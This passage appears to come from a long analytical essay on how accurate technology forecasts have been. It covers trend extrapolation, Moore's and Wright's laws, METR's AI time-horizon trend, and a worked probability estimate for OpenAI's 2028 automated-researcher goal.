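Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. The 2018 results did not show the same pattern. In the sample Mullins used for her statistical tests, about a third of the events predicted by experts had happened, whether or not on the predicted date, compared with two-thirds of those forecast from numerical trends.

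Mullins also concluded that every method did better than guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her test doesn't support this for expert opinion, which scored 17% after she removed outliers. The test could only identify methods that were clearly worse than guessing, and the expert sample was too small to show whether expert opinion was one of them. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he did not find the guessing benchmark convincing.

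Albright's judges rated about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but half or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for sensing, communication and other information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Chance would produce a gap like that either 0.4% or 3.5% of the time, depending on how they treated half-true forecasts.

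Forecasts about computing also did well in Fye and colleagues' sample. So did forecasts about autonomous and robotic technologies, though the researchers could not explain why. A reader in 2013 could have taken this as a reason to trust forecasts about self-driving cars.

### Early or late

The large studies seem to contradict the record of the 2010s on whether forecast dates tend to be too early or too late. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same in 2018. In Mullins's 2012 study, forecasters more often gave dates that were too late, according to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*.

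These comparisons cover only events that happened, because an event that has not happened has no date to compare. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's 2018 statistical analysis, 236 had come true and 187 had not. The 236 events came about a year earlier than forecast on average. But even if half of them came early, that would be only 28% of all 423 forecasts, and the rest came on time, late or not at all. The two earlier studies probably have the same problem, since Mullins reused their statistical tests. The *Deep Shift* respondents also looked too cautious when the comparison included only events that had happened.

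Some of the 187 forecasts, such as a forecast of a country's population in a particular year, could never have come true late, so not all of them can be called overdue. Still, the studies are poor evidence that technology forecasters do not tend towards optimism.

These studies all start from predictions that someone made, so they also miss the opposite error, an important technology that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation and consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes.

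### Amara's law

People credit Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, with the rule that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

Forecasters could overestimate growth in the early years and underestimate it later if they picture steady growth when the real growth compounds. Suppose a product has a million users and doubles that number every year, while a forecaster expects it to add ten million users a year. After three years, the forecast is 31 million and the product has 8 million. After eight years, the forecast is 81 million and the product has 256 million.

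This explanation doesn't fit many forecasts from the 2010s. Cisco assumed connected devices would keep doubling, and Digi-Capital modelled its augmented reality forecast on the growth of the smartphone, so neither expected slow, steady growth.

Chatbots fit the law well. Most chatbots from 2016 disappointed within a few years, but a decade later more than a billion people used AI assistants. The 2016 survey of AI researchers partly fits. Their near-term predictions were reasonably good, but their dates for advanced mathematics were decades too late.

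Headset forecasts do not fit Amara's law so far, because Goldman's ten-year forecast was much further above the outcome than IDC's forecasts for a year or two ahead. Kahn and Wiener's list does not fit either, since human hibernation had not arrived after 33 years. Mullins plotted timing errors against forecast horizon and found no trend, whereas the law predicts that events will come earlier relative to their forecasts as the horizon gets longer. Her data start at ten years, though, so they test only the law's claim about the long run.

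The law gives no dates, so a defender could always answer that ten or even 33 years is still the short run, and nothing could refute that. The law is a fairly good description of technologies that eventually succeeded, but a forecaster would have to know which ones will succeed before using it.

### The hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle is a more detailed version of the same idea. It is a curve on which expectations for a technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early users report problems, then climb gradually to a "plateau of productivity" as the technology becomes mainstream. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Gartner uses stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries to place each technology on the curve, and a full cycle can last from 10 to 30 years.

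The investor Michael Mullany compared twenty years of these charts in 2016. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's placements had held up "not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of his review, lists among his conclusions that many technologies die and that nobody noticed some major ones even as they became mainstream.

The Economist extended his work in 2024 by following technologies through Gartner's charts. It estimated that perhaps a fifth went through the whole cycle from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Of those that fell into the trough of disappointment, about six in ten did not recover. This implies that about half of the technologies entered the trough (a fifth divided by four-tenths). The others spread without a crash or disappeared before reaching it.

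The estimates are rough because Gartner chose which technologies to include and judged where each one stood. Some of the six in ten may also recover later, because a cycle can take thirty years. The share that never recovers is therefore probably lower, but it would have to be far lower for recovery to be the normal result. Gartner does not claim that recovery is certain. A speaker in its *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says that a technology sometimes enters the trough and "never comes out".

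Disappointment with a technology does not reliably predict later success. Robotaxis recovered after Ford and General Motors gave up on them, but headsets, which had disappointed by 2022, have not yet succeeded.

### Why forecasters expected too much

Executives and analysts have an incentive to make bold forecasts, because they can gain attention or investment long before anyone can check the predictions. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range forecasting projects seem to have had no plan to check their results, so the forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy. The most persuasive evidence from the 2010s comes from Ericsson, whose forecasts for planning its own business were much more accurate than those describing opportunities to shareholders.

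Incentives can't fully explain these errors. IDC sold the same kind of research throughout the decade, but its forecasts were far too high for Windows Phone and too low for AI. Fye and colleagues also found that the type of publication made no significant difference to accuracy, although publication type is only a crude measure of who stood to gain.

**Planning.** People tend to plan around how a project should go and ignore how similar projects went. In a 1994 paper, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, a delay ratio of 1.6. That was also longer than the 49 days they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

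This resembles what happened with cars, where companies missed their dates and kept setting new ones only a year or two away. It applies less directly to analysts, who were forecasting other companies' products. But analysts often started from those companies' launch plans, as IDC did with headsets, and so adopted their optimism.

A working demonstration proves that something is possible, but forecasters often treated it as proof that a product was close. This cause of error has the best support. In virtual reality, Abrash's technical predictions came close, while sales forecasts from the same year were off by a factor of more than twenty. In *Deep Shift*, predictions that something would happen for the first time were more accurate than predictions that adoption would reach a threshold. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were highly accurate when judged only on whether a system existed.

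Each step after the demonstration adds another chance of delay. Suppose a technology has to become reliable, get cheap enough, win legal approval, reach mass production and attract customers, and each step has an 80% chance of being on time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five are on time is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. A forecaster who thought each step would probably be on time could easily miss that at least one would probably be late.

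**Infrastructure, law and habits.** The consultancy Arthur D. Little argues that forecasters concentrate on technology and economics and underestimate social, political and behavioural factors. This is professional opinion, but most of the cases support it. Robotaxi companies needed depots and permits in every city, and internet access grew slowly in poor countries. Habits can matter even when there are no other obstacles. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, pointed out that the automated grocery stores on the 1967 list were technically feasible, but people did not want them. Companies offered headsets in dozens of countries and had the same problem.

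Conversely, a technology can spread very quickly if people can use it with equipment they already own. ChatGPT needed only a phone or computer and an internet connection. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed fifty years of manufacturing forecasts and found that adoption of the internet greatly exceeded expectations in the 1990s, while adoption of systems for integrating factories had fallen short in the 1980s.

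None of these causes explains why researchers expected so little of AI in mathematics and writing. The simplest explanation is that the method that succeeded did not exist when they answered in the spring of 2016, a year before the transformer paper. They could only judge how far the methods they knew would go.

### Whether one person's errors are consistent enough to correct

If a forecaster always erred in the same way, listeners could correct for it. Elon Musk is a good test because he has made many predictions with deadlines. *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, a study by Greenberg and M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found 43 whose deadlines had passed, excluding trivial predictions and those he could easily make true himself.

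| Subject | Predictions | True on time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla and cars | 17 | 2 |
| SpaceX | 10 | 2 |
| Society | 6 | 2 |
| Neuralink, his brain implant company | 2 | 1 |
| Everything else | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 7 (16%) |

Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for a date with a 50% chance of being right, so that half his predictions come true late and half early. If he had met that aim and the predictions were independent, the chance of seven or fewer successes would be about one in 200,000. One delay at Tesla can make several predictions wrong, so they are not independent, but the shortfall is far too large for that to explain all of it.

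Greenberg and his co-author searched Musk's posts and news coverage, and they acknowledge that journalists may report his failures more often than his successes. But his record would rise to 50% only if they had missed 29 successful predictions and no failed ones.

With 43 predictions, the 95% confidence interval for his hit rate runs from about 7% to 31%, so a listener could reasonably give his next dated prediction about a one-in-six chance of coming true on time. There are too few predictions on each subject to tell whether he is more accurate about rockets than about cars.

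Correcting his dates is much harder. The study records whether each prediction came true on time but not how late the others were, and his delays on self-driving cars varied widely. Tesla's first unsupervised public rides took five times as long as he had allowed in December 2015. Multiplying the time he allowed in his October 2024 forecast by five would have put unsupervised driving in August 2030, but Tesla began those limited rides only a few weeks after the 2024 forecast's deadline.

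## When extending a trend works and when it fails

Trend extrapolation means extending a past rate of change into the future. It was the most successful method in Mullins's 2018 study, though just under half of its forecasts came true. It works best for a technical quantity measured the same way for many years, such as the cost of a solar panel. It is much less reliable for predicting how many people will use a new product.

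### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

*p<sub>t</sub>* = *p*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>*μt*</sup>

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the cost at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. If *μ* is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

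Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

cost = *a* × *x*<sup>−*w*</sup>

In this formula, *x* is total production so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* measures how fast manufacturers learn. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*w*</sup>, so a *w* of 0.32 means each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

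If every factory closed for five years, Moore's law would still predict falling costs, but Wright's law would not. In practice, the two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall about 11% a year, which is the kind of steady decline Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

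### How wrong a trend forecast is likely to be

A trend line drawn on its own does not show how far the outcome may stray from it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, dealt with this by adding random shocks to Moore's law:

log cost next year = log cost this year + *μ* + a random shock

Next year's cost starts from wherever this year's shock left it, so the shocks accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate *μ* from a limited number of past yearly changes, *m*. For a horizon of *h* years, the variance of the forecast (the average squared error in the logarithm of cost) is roughly:

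variance ≈ *K*² × (*h* + *h*² ÷ *m*)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. In the brackets, *h* comes from the accumulating shocks, and *h*² ÷ *m* comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more in longer forecasts. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the brackets equal 10 + 20 = 30. With thirty yearly changes they equal 10 + 3.3 = 13.3, which makes the typical error about a third smaller.

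The solar module, the panel without its mounting and wiring, is a good example. It cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work with. They estimated *μ* as −0.10 and *K* as 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is:

$0.82 × e<sup>−0.10 × 17</sup> ≈ $0.15

variance ≈ 0.15² × (17 + 17² ÷ 33) ≈ 0.58

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.76. This gives a 95% range from about $0.03 to $0.67, which is too narrow because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's longer formula allows for such runs. It raises the standard deviation to 1.03 and widens the range to between $0.02 and $1.13, with about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

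Manufacturers were selling solar modules for around $0.10 a watt in 2024, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars, partly because they had built too many factories. The longer formula gives a central forecast of $0.27 for that year, with a range of $0.06 to $1.24. The price fell much faster than the trend but stayed just inside the range.

### Tests on past costs

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from earlier dates, ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They used only six years of data for each forecast, looked up to twenty years ahead, and checked 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. The simple version underestimated the average squared error by about half, so they added the allowance for runs. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast,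 but few of their data series were long enough to test this well.

They also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks. A forecaster should therefore be less sure about a cost that is halving every year than about one that is falling 5% a year.

The test somewhat favors the method because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They made this selection using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. The results show how well trends continue in technologies that kept improving, but an investor in a young technology does not yet know whether its costs will fall like those of transistors or rise like those of nuclear power.

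The obvious alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared old expert forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with what Moore's and Wright's laws would have predicted from the data available at the time. The two laws did better overall, but both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government support and growing markets had changed the whole energy sector. Forecasts for robotaxis and headsets usually err in the opposite direction, but they concern sales rather than costs.

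### Why adoption is harder

The number of people who use a product cannot grow exponentially forever, because the product runs out of people who want it. Forecasters often use a logistic curve instead, which is shaped like an S. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling *L*:

users = *L* ÷ (1 + *c* × e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)

The constant *c* sets the starting point, and *r* is the initial growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is *r* × (1 − users ÷ *L*), so a product at 5% of its ceiling is growing only 5% more slowly than it did at first, for example at 47.5% a year instead of 50%. Ordinary noise in the data can easily hide that difference.

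Suppose a gadget has 1.0, 1.5, 2.2, 3.2 and 4.8 million users in its first five years. The table shows an exponential and three logistic curves fitted to those figures, each extended by ten years.

| Assumed ceiling | Largest miss in the first five years | Users in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2.6% | 19 million |
| 100 million | 1.4% | 73 million |
| 1 billion | 1.2% | 192 million |
| None (exponential) | 1.2% | 235 million |

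*Each fit is a least-squares straight line through the logarithm of users or, for the logistic curves, through the logarithm of users ÷ (ceiling − users).*

All four curves fit the early data to within 3%, but ten years later the highest forecast is 12 times the lowest. The first curve fits slightly worse than the others, but no forecaster could rely on that difference, because estimates of the same shipments can differ by far more. For the first half of 2025, IDC and Omdia disagreed about shipments of headsets and display glasses by a factor of nearly two.

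The forecaster has to get the ceiling from somewhere else, typically a guess about how many people will want the product. Goldman Sachs, for instance, compared its headset forecast with the growth of smartphones. A logistic curve also never goes down, so no ceiling would have produced a forecast in which headset sales peaked in 2021 and then fell by more than half.

### Kurzweil's accelerating trends

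Ray Kurzweil based most of his predictions, which have received scores from 7% to 94%, on exponential trends. His life expectancy forecast shows how this can fail even when the underlying trend is real. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. People's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking as they aged.

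Life expectancy rose by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil rounded the gain up to almost half a year and assumed that it would accelerate, although life expectancy had risen in nearly a straight line since 1950. The world figure was also a poor guide to how long people can live, because much of the gain came from poor countries reducing early deaths, which rich countries had already done.

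A plain extrapolation would have worked well. Adding 0.2 years per year to the American life expectancy of about 77 in 2001 gives 79 for 2011, and the actual figure was just under 79. By 2016, Kurzweil still expected the change he had forecast, but by 2029, so his date had slipped by 1.2 years for each year that passed.

He also paid little attention to what caused a trend. He expected the growth of computing power to speed up. But many chip engineers around 2000 already expected from the physics that making transistors smaller would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, though the curve showed no sign of this.

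Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, but he argued that a new technology would always take over when the old one reached its limit. This does happen, and AI programs for language improved much faster once the transformer replaced earlier designs. Still, someone who assumes that a replacement will always arrive on time can defend any exponential forecast, however old the current technology is.

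### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then have AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, so a model with a five-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people five hours.

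The horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. It doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). At the end of November 2025, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast the horizon for the end of that year. She revised her forecast less than two months later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

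| Basis of the forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days | About 19 hours |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | About 39 hours |
| Cotra's guess in March | Over 100 hours |

Cotra changed her mind mainly because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On the old trend, it should have been a little over six hours. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one measurement was still compatible with the old trend. Her other evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that agents had completed some very precisely specified projects that would have taken people weeks.

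Later results suggest that she was right to raise her forecast. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used a broader capability index to estimate indirectly that the best horizon for 80% success was 26.7 hours on 1 September. The horizon for 50% success must be longer, so by this estimate AI passed the old trend's end-of-year figure four months early.

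People who expect further acceleration argue that long tasks are not much harder than medium ones. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argues that a model able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. Cotra adds that a project lasting months is often a bundle of shorter tasks that a team of agents could share. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

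Others expect growth to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge et al., 2026) argued in February that the existing data also fitted a curve whose growth would soon begin to slow. Its aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and as the gadget example shows, early data often fit both shapes. Progress has sped up since then, which is evidence against a slowdown in 2026 but little evidence about 2030.

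### Limits of the measure

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

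Multiplying task length by the same factor can add different amounts of difficulty, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress as models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range came from measuring progress by task length.

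The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. A March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker on work that required judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

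Naam argues that we can learn very little from the benchmark about work inside AI companies. From his figures, the 80% horizon on tasks from staff works out to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with the 26.7 hours he estimated for METR's tasks. Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible as described, no model can succeed 80% of the time, so the measured horizon falls to almost nothing. The gap is still too large to ignore, and Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend.

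### A trend that broke upward

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different series. A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next piece of a text, and the *loss* measures how badly it does so:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the piece that came next)

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. A model that always gave the correct next piece of code a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

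In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Extending the first line from February to late November would have given a fall of less than 0.02, but the second line gives almost 0.12.

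The new, steeper slope may mostly reflect OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If this explanation is right, the average fall in loss over the whole period, roughly 0.045 a year, would be a better guide to the next few years than either line. Alternatively, AI may have started to speed up the research itself, in which case the steep line could continue. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

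The measurement may also exaggerate the break. GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a worry that the figures may not be corrected for this change. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the first line too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026. The sample of code was also small.

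Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two other measures, the ECI and MCI, which are broad indices of what finished models can do, stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as pages of step-by-step reasoning.

Loss does not measure anything a model learns in later stages of training, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A forecaster who tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, although its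 models learned to reason through hard problems and reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in that period.

### From test results to use and revenue

A long, steady trend in test results is good evidence that AI will soon be able to do somewhat harder tasks of the same kind. Anyone who predicts otherwise should be able to say what will stop the trend. The evidence weakens quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. If the logarithm of METR's horizon behaves like the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, the typical error of a ten-year forecast based on six years of data is nearly five times that of a one-year forecast.

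Test results are a much poorer guide to revenue. The test loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in 2024 and 2025, yet the company's revenue more than tripled between those years. In 2026 the loss fell faster than ever, but by November OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown for two months. That is a short period, and customers may have preferred a rival, since Anthropic's revenue was rising quickly. An industry-wide trend can't be used to predict which company will benefit.

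How much people use a technology depends on its reliability, its price, the law and their habits, as well as on what it can do. Forecasts of use or revenue are therefore usually better when they extend past use or revenue, as Ericsson's did for mobile data, and treat test results as a reason to expect the trend to change.

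## Discounting a confident claim about AI today

A reader who meets a confident claim about AI can work out a probability for it in seven steps.

1. Split the claim into capability, deployment and revenue.
2. Write resolution criteria for each part that matters, with a deadline and a data source.
3. Choose a reference class for each part.
4. Apply that class's delay ratios, or its base rate if the claim has no clear starting date.
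5. Adjust for the forecaster's own record and interests, unless the reference class already reflects them.
6. Check the result against a measured trend, if there is one.
7. State a probability by a date and record it where other people can score it.

Step 5 has a condition because it is easy to apply the same discount twice. Carmakers' delay ratios already include the effect of their wish to impress investors. Someone who doubles a carmaker's timetable because carmakers run late, then adds two years because carmakers have something to sell, corrects for the same bias twice. Forecasters may also have already corrected their own predictions. *AI 2027* moved its dates later after progress in 2025 fell behind its scenario, so a reader who stretched the new dates by the old delay would discount too much.

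### Choosing the reference class

People who expect fast change often object that cars and headsets are the wrong comparison for software, which needs no depots or new devices. Revenue growth supports this objection. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

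The objection is right about how quickly people start using AI and paying for it, but it is weaker for claims that AI will do a job without supervision. An employer then has to check the work, decide who answers for mistakes and change the jobs around it, which is closer to what robotaxi companies faced. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news log attached to a public list of dated AI forecasts, describes a study in which programmers with AI agents wrote more code but did not finish more software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

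Different parts of one claim can therefore belong to different classes.

| Kind of claim | Reference class | Record |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do a task with checkable answers | Forecasts of AI's abilities | Delay ratios mostly from 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Something will happen for the first time | *Deep Shift* "firsts" | 4 of 8 happened |
| Customers will spend a given amount on AI | AI revenue forecasts | Up to 4.5 times too low |
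| AI will work without supervision in the real world | Companies' robotaxi promises | Median delay ratio of at least 1.9 |
| A large share of people or of the economy will change | *Deep Shift* thresholds | 0 of 13 reached |

If two classes fit equally well, the honest course is to calculate both answers and report both.

### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

On 28 October 2025 Sam Altman described OpenAI's plan for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the second goal as an AI that could handle entire research projects by itself. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the month as March 2028. OpenAI has not changed the date since, but it may have softened the description. Its *Research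 acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the goal as a researcher that "can work under human supervision".

This is an aim, so OpenAI never said how likely it was. The question here is how likely the company is to meet it on time. The aim is mostly about capability. It doesn't mention revenue, and deployment is unusually easy because OpenAI only has to persuade its own staff to use the system. One possible set of criteria treats a month of skilled work as a small research project:

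*True if, in any month up to March 2028, OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention at least half of the research tasks given to them that would take a skilled person 160 hours or more.*

The closest reference class is recent claims about capability by AI companies and AI forecasters. OpenAI says it met its intern goal on time, which gives a delay ratio of 1.0. Amodei's forecast about code had a ratio of 1.2 at his own company, *AI 2027* is at 1.3, and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 is already over 1.5. The median is about 1.3. Four famous cases are a very small class, so other medians are worth trying too.

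Delay ratios vary a lot, and a forecaster has to allow for that. Suppose they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of two of the median *m*. The chance that an event has happened by the time the delay ratio reaches *r* is then:

F(*r*) = Φ(ln(*r* ÷ *m*) ÷ ln 2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. About 13 of the 29 months that OpenAI allowed have passed, so ratios below 0.46 are no longer possible, and the chance of success by the deadline is:

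(F(1) − F(0.46)) ÷ (1 − F(0.46))

| Median delay ratio | Where it comes from | Chance by March 2028 | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | OpenAI's intern goal | 43% | 84% |
| 1.3 | Recent claims about AI | 31% | 75% |
| 2.0 | Companies' robotaxi promises | 14% | 53% |
| 5.0 | Musk's "complete autonomy" | 1% | 11% |

The choice of class matters far more than the assumed spread. If two-thirds of ratios fell within a factor of three instead of two, the 31% would become 28%.

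OpenAI published a second report in November, which makes it possible to check for a trend. The report estimates how often agents finished research tasks without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

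The middle of each band, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the logarithm of the odds of success was −0.16 at 2.8 hours and −0.62 at 5.7, a fall of 0.46 for a doubling of task length. Working backwards, agents would succeed half the time on tasks of:

2.8 ÷ 2<sup>0.16 ÷ 0.46</sup> ≈ 2.2 hours

The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the length doubled roughly every five months. Reaching 160 hours takes about six more doublings.

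| Doubling time | 40-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks | 1,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | August 2027 | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| 5 months | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 7.5 months | May 2029 | August 2030 | April 2032 |

If the measured trend continues, OpenAI would meet the criterion in May 2029, which gives a delay ratio of about 1.5. Using 1.5 as the median ratio lowers the chance that OpenAI meets the criterion by March 2028 from 31% to about 26%.

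Four percentages are weak evidence for such a long-range forecast. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and success rates ranged from 25% for code that serves models to customers to 79% for monitoring training runs. It is also unclear how long a task must be before it represents a researcher's whole job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the same problem about automated programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and doubted that any finite task length would be enough.

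### Whether AI will speed up its own development

The calculation could be too pessimistic if AI speeds up AI research. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, as they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

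The objection is a good one, but OpenAI's staff were using agents heavily between March and October, so the five-month doubling time already includes whatever help the agents gave. A forecaster who halved that time because AI has doubled the pace of research would count the same speed-up twice. To meet the criterion in time, OpenAI would soon need to double its pace again.

That could happen, though parts of the research that AI does not speed up will limit the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues along these lines that a large rise in code output need not bring an equal rise in research speed. If programming takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it eight times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by:

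1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

Under Kwa's assumptions, even free, instant code could only double the pace. Some of his colleagues disagree with those assumptions, and researchers could get round the limit by running more cheap experiments instead of thinking for longer. But OpenAI reported in September that planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced, and that a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It also expects computing power to become a tighter constraint as other constraints ease.

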